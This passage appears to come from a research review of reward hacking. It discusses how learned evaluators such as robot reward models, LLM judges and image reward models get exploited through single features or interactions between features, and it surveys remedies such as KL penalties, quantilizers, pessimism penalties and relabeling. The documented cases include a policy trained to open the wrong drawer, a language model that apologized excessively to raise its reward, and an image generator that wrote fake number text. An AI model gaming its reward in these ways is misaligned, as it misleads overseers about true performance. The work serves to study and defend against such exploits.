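The proposed explanation is that dropout makes the reward for exploiting one criterion unreliable. Suppose one answer leads the average answer by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If training drops each criterion with probability one half, both leads average 2 points. But the first answer's lead is either 0 or 4, while the second's is usually between 1 and 3. Noisier rewards slow learning, so the model should learn the single-criterion exploit more slowly. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an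 established mechanism.

The detailed results fit it reasonably well. With half the criteria dropped, the gold judge accepted 55.9% of science criteria on comparisons, up from 41.9%. The share barely changed for medical communication, which a template can satisfy more easily.

Dropout is less effective when criteria are similar, because a model can still get credit from a near-copy of a dropped criterion. If three criteria reward the same thing, dropping each independently with probability one half removes all three only one time in eight, while dropping them as a block removes them half the time. Block dropout improved the gold score further in both subjects and at every model size.

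Putting more weight on the criteria that best separated a model's answers lowered the later medical score to 27.0%, possibly because it strengthened the reward for criteria the model was already exploiting.

### Robots that open the wrong drawer

An evaluator can also fail while true performance is improving. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied Robometer, a reward model that scores video frames of a robot together with a written instruction. In one task, the robot was instructed to open the middle drawer, and the drawer above it was already partly open. A simulator recorded the true outcome.

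Before training, the robot opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and wrongly opened the upper one in 14.1%. The table shows how these rates changed after training with different rewards.

| Reward | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True outcome from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

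Someone who tracked only the success rate would have concluded that training with Robometer was working. The problem also appeared on a physical robot, tested in 120 trials per condition. Wrong-drawer failures occurred in 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training with Robometer, and 10.0% after training with the true outcome.

### How average accuracy hid the problem

Robometer also seemed accurate before the robot was trained. Given a random success and a random failure from the untrained robot's attempts, Robometer scores the success higher about 85% of the time. When the failure involves the wrong drawer, this drops to 54%, barely better than chance.

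Wrong drawers made up only 17% of the failures, so Robometer's 54% accuracy on them had little effect on its overall accuracy. In most of the other failures, the robot made little progress. Robometer ranked successes above the other failures about 91% of the time, so its overall accuracy was 0.17 × 54% + 0.83 × 91% = 85%. With a different starting policy, Robometer usually ranked wrong drawers above successes, but its overall accuracy was still 81%.

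Training made these wrong-drawer failures more common because they scored far above average. Their mean score was 0.61, compared with 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all attempts. Optimization with a KL penalty weights outcomes by exp(score/β), so weak optimization makes any type of outcome with an above-average score more common.

If every attempt received the average score for its type, which is about 0.18 for the remaining failures, and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-drawer attempts from 14% to 23%. Successes score highest, but both types would replace attempts that achieve little.

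Luo and colleagues used this reasoning to predict failures on another task, in which a robot had to stack a red cube on a block beside a decoy cube. The untrained robot chose a cube by its position, so a wrong stack mainly replaced a correct one. They therefore compared the scores of those two outcomes. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the arrangement where they predicted a problem, and fell from 18% to zero in the two where they predicted none.

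This check was right in all nine studies across both tasks, and the researchers made seven of the predictions before training. It needs 120 to 512 labeled attempts, while one training run uses 5,040. But the check compares scores only for types of outcome that people have labeled, so someone has to think of the wrong-object failure in advance.

The researchers also found a way to repair the scoring. After each simulated attempt, they put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original place, rendered the frames again and scored the new frames, so opening the wrong drawer earned no credit. Drawer success rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had failed, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%.

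### The drawer failure as an interaction

An exploit comes from a single feature if the evaluator is wrong about that feature's own contribution, and from an interaction if the evaluator is right about each feature's separate contribution but wrong about their joint effect. The drawer failure is the clearest documented candidate for an interaction.

A robot should open the upper drawer when the instruction names that drawer, but not when it names the middle one. If a match between instruction and action scores 1 and a mismatch scores 0, the calculation used for the two drugs gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. No additive evaluator of the instruction and the action can represent these scores, because it would rank any two actions the same way under every instruction.

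Luo and colleagues tested this by changing the instruction. When the instruction named the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. They concluded that Robometer identified the kind of task but not the drawer the instruction named.

This is good evidence that the evaluator missed an interaction, but it doesn't show that the combination was absent from its training data. Robometer may have been trained on similar mismatches without learning from them. The researchers recommend adding training examples in which a robot performs the right action on the wrong object, which would help distinguish these explanations.

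### Exploits of a single feature

Most documented exploits are simpler. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model kept apologizing because this raised its scores, and training collapsed. No special combination of features was necessary, because the reward model overrated apologies in general. The paper gives no counts, so the case doesn't show how often such exploits happen.

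Length is the best-known example. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, one standard reinforcement learning method made a small Qwen model's answers 47% longer. The model's win rate in a common comparison test rose by 10.6 points, but by only 5.9 after correcting for length. The answers probably improved, but much of the apparent gain came from their length.

People favor longer answers too, so a preference for length isn't necessarily an error. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, measured a length bias of 17.3% for language-model judges and 12.9% for people. Only the difference between these figures suggests that the models overrate length compared with people.

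Formatting has a larger effect on some judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared plain-text answers with Markdown versions that had the same content but added headings, bullets and bold type. On 30 pairs, four of five judge models chose the Markdown version 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average. The order of the answers, which earlier studies had emphasized, hardly mattered.

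Image generators also exploit single features. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), a generator began adding unrequested people late in training, and its style drifted toward animation.

Overclaiming in the rubric experiments doesn't fit into this list because it measures the judge's errors without identifying the features that caused them. The late answers were repetitive, heavily formatted and, in science, very long. Any of these features could have misled the judge, alone or in combination, and Yang and colleagues didn't vary them separately.

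The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classifies exploits by where they act, such as on surface features, on the evaluator or on the surrounding software. It lists verbosity, flattery, politeness and formatting as surface exploits, but its scheme doesn't record whether an exploit needs several features together.

### Images with familiar parts

Some image exploits look more like interactions between features. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a generator with three different rewards and with a combination of two of them. In all four setups, the generator produced duplicated limbs, distorted tennis rackets and merged objects, such as a human body with a bear's head, where each part is ordinary but the combination is wrong.

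The researchers then gave eight existing reward models 202 pairs of images, one with such a defect and one without. Counting ties as half, the models scored the image without the defect higher only 39% to 68% of the time. Two of them gave equal scores to about 70% of the pairs. These rewards were often insensitive to the defect, so training on them created little pressure to remove it.

Whether this counts as an interaction depends on how we list the features. If the features are body parts, the evaluator misses how they fit together, but if "contains a visible defect" is itself a feature, the evaluator ignores only that feature. Hong and colleagues' fix treats defects as a single feature by asking a vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The model chose correctly in 80% of the pairs, and adding it to the other rewards made the generated images more realistic.

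*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used a vision-language model to reward an image generator for drawing a requested number of animals. The generator instead learned to write text resembling the number. One image had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles.

The text might have raised the score by itself, which would make this a single-feature exploit. Or it might have raised it only together with turtles, or only when it matched the number in the prompt. Scoring the text without the turtles, the turtles without the text, and both with a different prompt would distinguish these explanations, but the published example includes only the finished image.

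### Tests that could detect interactions in judges

Most tests of judges were not designed to detect interactions between features. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) builds pairs of answers that differ mainly in one attribute, and notes that other attributes may change by accident. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites a preferred answer to neutralize its formatting, length, tone or stock phrases, and checks whether the reward model's preference flips. A flip shows that the preference depended on surface features. To show whether those features interact, the test would also have to change them separately and together.

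A factorial test scores every combination of changes to an answer, so it can detect interactions between biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) applies a catalogue of nine judge biases, though five of the tests can't be used on a reward model that scores each answer alone. Testing nine yes/no cues one at a time takes 10 versions of an answer, including the original. Adding every pair of cues brings the total to 46, and testing all combinations takes 512. As of December 2026, full factorial tests of judge biases are hard to find, if any exist, so the shortage of known interactions is only weak evidence that interactions are rare.

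Such a test also has to measure effects on the score rather than on the chance of winning. Suppose two cues each add 2 to an answer's score. In the Bradley-Terry formula, either cue alone raises the chance of winning against an otherwise equal answer from 50% to 88%, and both together raise it to 98%. The combined gain is 48 percentage points, less than the 76 from adding the two separate gains, so the cues appear to interact even though their effects on the score are additive.

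This makes one recent result hard to interpret. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) gave judges irrelevant information, such as an answer's supposed source or its author's ethnicity, which changed verdicts moderately on factual questions and more on creative writing. The cues may affect scores more in creative writing, which would be an interaction between cue and task. But factual answers may also differ more clearly in quality, leaving fewer close decisions for a cue to change.

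*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) provides clearer evidence. Judges chose between a plain answer and the same answer with a bullet in front, and their preference for the bullet depended on the length of the text. If the score were a sum of separate contributions from format and length, the length contribution would cancel because both versions contain the same text, and the preference would not vary with length. The result suggests that format and length interact, though the effect is small and no optimizer is known to have exploited it.

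Outside language models, *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks directly for interactions between features in learned rewards that depend on distances to exhibits. It varies two distances over their whole range while holding the other 13 features at their medians, then subtracts the best additive fit. The remainder is the interaction between the two distances that the reward model has learned.

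Researchers could do the same with an answer's length and formatting by writing versions that cover every combination and scoring each one. They would also need people's ratings of the same versions, because people may value some combinations differently from the sum of their parts. For example, bullets can make a long answer easier to read but make a short one look fussy, so a judge would be right to score them higher in long answers than in short ones.

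## Limiting the search and widening the training data

A factorial test can show which features interact in a judge, but only among the features that someone thought to vary. Other remedies don't require a list of the interactions an evaluator gets wrong. Some keep the optimizer close to familiar outcomes, and others give the evaluator new training examples. Protein ensembles and rubric dropout don't require such a list either, but they only reduced the losses from optimization.

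### Smaller searches and KL penalties

The simplest limit is to search less, since the average true value in the 25-feature example peaks near best-of-33.

A KL penalty can have a similar effect if developers choose its strength well. The penalized optimizer raises each feature by 1/β, so the average true value is 25/β − 30/β². This peaks at 5.2 when β is 2.4. Doubling β to 4.8 lowers the average to 3.9, but halving it to 1.2 removes the entire gain. In this example, then, a penalty that is too strong does less harm than one that is too weak. Developers can't find the best β from the evaluator's score, because the score keeps rising as the penalty weakens, so they have to measure true value at several strengths.

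### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a different limit, the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. It starts from a base distribution of ordinary candidates, such as the actions a person might take, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

A quantilizer picks at random from the top-ranked fraction q of ordinary candidates. No candidate becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so the expected harm of any kind rises by at most the same factor. If one in 10,000 ordinary candidates is disastrous, the worst case is that all the disastrous ones rank in the top 10%. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would then pick a disastrous candidate one time in 1,000.

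Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, because it makes no outcome more than n times as likely, but a quantilizer gets the highest expected score possible under such a limit. In the 25-feature example, picking from the top 10% gives an average S of 8.8, compared with 7.7 for best-of-10. The average true value is 6.1 for the top 10%, 5.9 for the top 1% and −3.5 for the top millionth.

A quantilizer's protection depends on its base distribution. If the distribution contains only the single-drug patients, the quantilizer never combines the drugs. But if it contains equal shares of neither drug, A alone, B alone and both drugs, the additive evaluator scores the combination highest, so a quantilizer with q = 0.25 always picks the harmful pair.

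MIRI notes that quantilizers also do poorly in repeated games. If each of ten successive choices can make an action ten times as likely, a particular sequence can become 10^10 times as likely. But a quantilizer is less likely than a satisficer to turn itself into a maximizer, as long as doing so is rare in the base distribution.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee holds. If the score never underestimates true value, and overestimates it by k on average in the base distribution, a quantilizer's average overestimate is at most k/q. The guarantee fails if the score can underestimate without limit, because underestimates can then cancel out overestimates in the average. Suppose true value is 9 below the score for the top-scoring 10% of candidates and 1 above it for the rest. The average difference is zero, but a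 quantilizer with q = 0.1 always picks a candidate whose true value is 9 below its score. For this reason, the guarantee doesn't cover the 25-feature example, even though picking from the top 10% works well there.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments with a flawed score. In one, a hopping robot earned its score by leaning forward, while its true performance depended on moving forward without falling. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced high scores but poor true performance in all three, and quantilizers did better.

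Quantilizers compared less favorably with imitation of the human demonstrations. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only environment where the guarantee applied. The quantilizers were networks trained on a limited number of top demonstrations, so they only approximated the method in the theorem.

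### Preserving the distribution of features

Armstrong, who described siren worlds, has also suggested limiting how much an optimizer changes the features of outcomes. In his example, an AI learns from surgeons who cut out tumors and is scored on how few cancer cells remain. It could use a scalpel as they do, switch to a more effective laser, or dissolve the patient in acid, which removes every cancer cell.

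Both the laser and the acid are new, so a rule against new methods would exclude both. Armstrong instead has the AI record which features accompany successful operations, such as the patient surviving for years afterward, and keep the distribution of those features roughly the same. This rules out the acid and allows the laser.

It also preserves features that nobody wants. Successfully treated patients live longer, so they pay more taxes and are more likely to develop dementia. An AI that preserved these features would remind patients to file their tax returns and avoid reducing their risk of dementia. Armstrong would let people say which features the AI may ignore, and would loosen the limits gradually as they gave feedback.

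Preserving each feature's distribution separately would not prevent harmful combinations. Suppose half of a clinic's patients take a full dose of A and the other half take a full dose of B, so every patient's true value is 1. If the clinic gave both drugs to half the patients and neither to the rest, half would still take A, half would still take B, and the average additive score would remain 1, but the average true value would fall to −1. Preventing this requires preserving how often the drugs are taken together, which becomes harder to estimate as the number of features grows.

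### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty can also fail when errors are independent of true value, if very large errors are common enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. A normal distribution is light-tailed.

If the starting scores are heavy-tailed, an optimizer can provably raise the average score by any amount while keeping the KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, by producing extremely high-scoring answers slightly more often. In a constructed example, one in t³ starting answers scores above t, for every t above 1.

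| Answers made more common | Their starting share | Their new share | Rise in average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
| Score above 1,000,000 | 1 in 10^18 | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0003 |

If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same rise would take at least 112.5 nats. In the second row, 99,999 of every 100,000 answers are as good as before, so average true value barely changes if the extreme scores come from errors.

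When errors are light-tailed, weakening the penalty can instead raise average true value without limit. This holds if true value is also light-tailed, has no upper limit and is independent of the error. Kwa and colleagues prove similar results for selecting outcomes that score above a threshold.

Whether the error is independent of the true value matters as much as whether it is light-tailed. In the 25-feature example, the additive evaluator's error is 0.1P, which is light-tailed but depends on the same features as the true value. Optimizing with a weak KL penalty therefore still selects outcomes that are worse than average. Testing only whether the errors are light-tailed would miss this problem.

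*Catastrophic Goodhart* gives another case where light tails aren't enough. In it, true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The score is exact when the true value is below −1 or above 1, but has a normal error with a variance of 4 when the true value is between them. The error averages zero at every true value, but almost all outcomes with very high scores have true values between −1 and 1.

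Kwa and colleagues measured the distribution of scores from two real reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the units of text that language models process) with each model. With the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, they also scored 16,000 sequences written by a Llama model. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's text were approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

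A direct search also found sequences that Starling scored highly. Llama was so unlikely to write the best one that using it for 1% of answers would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The same KL divergence would be enough to select the top one in 630,000 ordinary answers.

These results suggest the two models' errors are light-tailed, but there are more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and a stronger search might find higher scores. The researchers also think errors and true value are probably not independent. That dependence could explain why Gao and colleagues saw true scores decline, although the reward models in that experiment may instead have had heavy-tailed errors.

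Developers can prevent heavy tails in the score by capping it, but this discards information when true value is heavy-tailed. With capped rewards, a trading system would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

The limits so far don't estimate how reliable the evaluator is for each outcome. Pessimistic selection does, by subtracting a penalty that should be larger where the score is less reliable. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, calculate the penalty from a reward model's internal features:

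1. They generate ordinary answers to a set of training questions and record the reward model's internal values at one layer.
2. They train a small second network, the predictor, to reproduce those values from the same answers.
3. For a new answer, they measure the predictor's squared error and subtract a multiple of it from the reward score.
4. They keep the answer with the highest result.

The predictor should make small errors on answers like those it trained on and larger errors on unusual ones. Training it requires questions but no judgments of which answers are good.

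Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and tested it on GSM8K and two harder sets. A small Llama model wrote up to 512 candidate answers to each question. The table shows the percentage of selected answers that were correct, first at the number of candidates that gave the highest percentage and then at 512.

| Test | Reward score alone | Score minus penalty | Penalty alone |
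|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty reduced the decline on every test. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward score and choosing the most familiar answer worked best, which suggests the reward model was a poor guide there.

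Some of the improvement may come from a single feature. In one example, the reward model's first choice among 1,000 answers was long, wrong and not in the required format. The penalty moved it to 996th place, and the researchers suggest that the missing format was the reason. In another example, a short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th place to first.

The mathematical argument for the method also does not account for unseen combinations. It represents each answer as a list of numbers and assumes that the reward score is exact within a limited set of directions, so that errors occur only when an answer moves in some other direction. The penalty measures how far the answer moves in those other directions. In the two-drug example, the patients on A alone and B alone cover both directions. The pair (1, 1) is the sum of their doses, so its penalty would be zero.

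The predictor's error on a new combination depends on the reward model's internal values. If these are roughly a sum of separate contributions from each feature, the predictor may reproduce them accurately, so its error gives no warning. In the experiments, larger predictors reproduced the internal values more accurately but selected fewer correct answers than most of the small ones, apparently because they also reproduced the values of unusual answers too well.

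### Keeping designs close to the data

Yao, Gardner and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization*, apply a similar idea to designs such as molecules. They train a second network, the source critic, to give higher values to designs from the training data than to the optimizer's proposals. The search then maximizes

surrogate score − λ × (average critic value of the data − critic value of the proposal).

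The method penalizes a proposal if a critic scores it as less like the data than the average training example. It retrains the critic during the search and automatically adjusts λ, the weight of the penalty. With only one design to test on each of eight tasks, the method beat the best training example on six tasks and the same search without the critic on seven.

On one task, the best molecules are long chains with few rings. The unconstrained search proposed a molecule with two rings, although only 2.7% of the training molecules had two or more. The surrogate's typical error was 25.5 for those molecules and 4.6 overall. With the critic, the search proposed a long chain without rings, which scored 22.1, compared with 11.3 for the best training molecule. The critic helped here with a rare feature rather than a new combination of common ones.

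Fu and Levine's *Offline Model-Based Optimization via Normalized Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2021) uses a penalty that can respond to an unseen combination of features. Because an ensemble can be confident and wrong where data are scarce, the method instead adds the proposed design to the training data with each possible label in turn and retrains the surrogate each time. If the surrogate can fit every label equally well, the data provide little information about the design, and its estimate becomes an average over the whole range of labels.

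In the two-drug example, an evaluator with an interaction term can give the pair (1, 1) any label without changing its fit to the single-drug patients. Their labels range from 0 to 1, so the estimate for the pair is about 0.5, and the optimizer correctly selects one drug. An additive evaluator can't do this because the single-drug patients fix its score for the pair at 2. The method therefore requires a surrogate that can represent the missing interaction. The method also takes a lot of computation, so Fu and Levine approximate it by updating 20 to 40 surrogates during the search.

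### Does distance reveal new combinations?

Pessimism often rests on the assumption that an evaluator is more reliable closer to its training data. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report a possible exception in *Pessimism's Paradox*. They trained a language model to stay close to its starting behavior, using three strengths of this constraint, and then optimized it against three reward models. The strongest constraint produced answers closer to the reward models' training data, with an average distance of 0.163 compared with 0.175 for the weakest. But the reward models disagreed more about those answers, with a standard deviation of 2.09 compared with 1.80.

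The paper also concludes that staying closer caused more reward hacking, but the evidence is weak. The result comes from only three settings, and the measured gap between proxy and true reward was mostly negative, the opposite of what reward hacking would produce. The paper's proof about one step of the proposed mechanism also implies the reverse of what it claims.

The result about distance is still plausible, because an answer can be close to the average of the data without resembling any example. Sahoo and colleagues measured the angle between an answer's internal values and the average of the training examples. In the two-drug example, if equal numbers of patients took A and B, the average dose points in the same direction as (1, 1), so the untested pair has a distance of zero. The patients the evaluator learned from each have a distance of 0.29.

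In simple cases, measuring the distance to the nearest examples works better than checking each feature separately. *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022), a comparison of 30 anomaly detection methods, includes "dependency anomalies", which keep the usual values of each feature but remove the relationships between features. *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement* (2026) points out that detecting these requires considering features jointly. *AD-MERCS* (2023) tested several methods on 30 two-dimensional patterns whose anomalies looked normal on each feature alone. Distance to the nearest neighbors worked best, and a method that checked one feature at a time came last.

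With many features, distance becomes less informative. In the 25-feature example, an outcome's squared distance from the center is the sum of its squared features. This sum averages 25 for starting outcomes (with a standard deviation of 7.1) and 47.6 for the winner of best-of-a-million. About one starting outcome in 240 is that far from the center, but only one in 1.7 million has an S as high as the winner's.

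For independent features, this much selection adds about 22.6 to the squared distance, however many features there are. The standard deviation of that squared distance grows with the number of features, so the rise is 3.2 standard deviations with 25 features, 1.6 with 100 and 0.16 with 10,000. With 10,000 features, a distance check would miss the winner, even though its combination of features is just as rare as with 25.

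Detectors that measure distance in a network's internal values have had mixed results. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) found correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 between the results of several such detectors, so combining them would add little. In some tests they did no better than chance, while detectors based on estimates of how each internal value affected the output did slightly better.

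*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) argues that common image detectors fail to flag familiar parts in a new arrangement. For instance, a cup and a basket both have a body and a handle, so a detector that checks small patches separately finds nothing unusual about a cup if baskets are among its known examples. A detector that summarizes the whole image can lose the arrangement. The paper's method identifies the parts, then compares them and their arrangement with stored examples. It reduced false alarms or misses in the paper's tests, but it requires a list of the relevant parts for each kind of object.

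Even a perfect detector of new combinations would not show which ones the evaluator misjudges. In the gene experiments, a standard distance measure barely correlated with the size of the error.

### Good outcomes that the limits exclude

All these restrictions also exclude new outcomes that are better than anything in the training data. The only completely safe choice is to keep the best design already measured, as Fu and Levine note, but in many fields it should be possible to do better. The Design-Bench tasks involved the same tradeoff between safety and improvement.

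In the version of the 25-feature example where each pair of high values adds value, best-of-33 gives a true value of about 15 and best-of-a-million gives about 51. Limiting the search to 33 candidates, which prevents a loss in the original example, therefore gives up most of the gain here. The additive evaluator gives the same scores in both versions, so telling them apart requires measuring true value.

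Fu and Levine's method has the same weakness with the beneficial drug pair, where each drug alone is worth −0.5 and both together are worth 2. The single-drug labels range from −0.5 to 0, so the estimate for the pair is about −0.25, and the optimizer chooses no treatment.

Yu and colleagues criticize methods that keep the whole distribution of answers close to the starting one, because these methods penalize all unusual answers, including better ones that the reward model scores correctly. The penalty they propose is more selective, but it still penalizes an unusual good answer as much as an unusual bad one if the predictor's errors on the two are the same.

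How much caution makes sense also depends on how many designs people can test, because with many tests a few very good designs can make up for many bad ones. On the molecule task, when Yao and colleagues tested one design, the average true score was 21.3 with the critic and −52.5 without it. When they tested 128 and kept the best, the averages were 122.1 with the critic and 135.3 without it. That difference is small compared with the variation between runs, but the critic no longer gave an advantage.

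### Labeling what the optimizer finds

Developers can measure some unfamiliar outcomes instead of avoiding them. After each search, they find the true values of the outcomes the optimizer selected, add the labeled outcomes to the training data and retrain the evaluator. This gives the evaluator training data from the region the optimizer reached.

In the two-drug example, the optimizer first proposes (1, 1), and a test shows that its true value is −2. An evaluator of the form a + b + c·ab can then be fitted with c = −4, which makes it score every combination correctly.

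The new label only partly corrects an additive evaluator. When the evaluator is refitted as closely as possible to all four treatments, its scores are 1 for no treatment, 0 for either drug alone and −1 for both. It now ranks the harmful pair last, but it ranks no treatment first, even though one drug is better. Relabeling therefore works only if the evaluator can represent the interaction that caused the error.

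More features require more rounds. In the 25-feature example, the true value of one winner gives only one equation for 300 unknown pair terms. The retrained evaluator may lower its score for that winner but still overrate others, which the next search will find. The same thing happened when KataGo was repeatedly trained against adversaries: each version resisted the old attacks but not the next one. Yu and colleagues consider it impossible to list every way of exploiting a reward model, although it is fairly easy to collect examples of good answers.

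Relabeling also corrects overestimates more readily than underestimates. The optimizer never proposes the beneficial drug pair because the evaluator scores it too low, so nobody measures it and the error remains. Developers can find underestimated outcomes only by also testing some that score poorly.

Collecting labels can also be difficult or harmful. A laboratory can easily measure a failed protein, but testing a harmful pair of drugs on patients injures them. People who label written answers have to recognize the errors that misled the evaluator, and they may share some of its biases.

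### Covering every pair

Developers can also choose combinations in advance, regardless of how the evaluator scores them. Ten yes/no features have 1,024 combinations, but six examples can show every pair of features in all four settings (both off, either one on alone, and both on).

| Example | Features that are on |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 |
| 4 | 1, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 |
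| 5 | 2, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10 |
| 6 | 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 |

Every feature is off in the first example and on in three of the other five. There are ten ways to choose three examples from five, and each feature is on in a different group of three. Any two of these groups overlap, so any two features are on together in at least one example. Because the groups differ, each feature is also on in at least one example where the other is off.

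This design is good for checking whether any pair causes an obvious failure by itself, such as a program crash, but it isn't enough to estimate each pair's effect. Features 1 and 10 are on together only in example 4, along with features 4, 5, 7 and 8. If that example has a low value, the cause could be any of its 15 pairs, a single feature or a larger group.

A model with a constant, ten single-feature terms and 45 pair terms has 56 adjustable numbers. Six examples give only six equations, which are too few to determine even the 11 numbers in an additive evaluator, which has no pair terms. If features interact only in pairs, measuring the baseline, each feature alone and each pair alone determines all 56 numbers.

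Measurement error further increases the number of measurements needed. Calculating an interaction takes four values, as in the two-drug example, so its standard error is twice that of a single measurement. Reducing it to the error of a single measurement would take four measurements of each value.

Covering every pair also leaves larger groups uncovered. Three yes/no features have eight settings, so six examples can't show all the settings of any group of three. In the table, features 1, 6 and 9 are never all on together, although each pair of them is on together in at least one example. Twelve examples can cover every setting of every three features, but groups of four have 16 settings, so covering them takes at least 16 examples.

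The 56 measurements have the same gap because none was taken with three features on. If features 1, 6 and 9 are harmful only when all three are present, an evaluator with only single and pair terms will overrate that combination, and an optimizer may select it.
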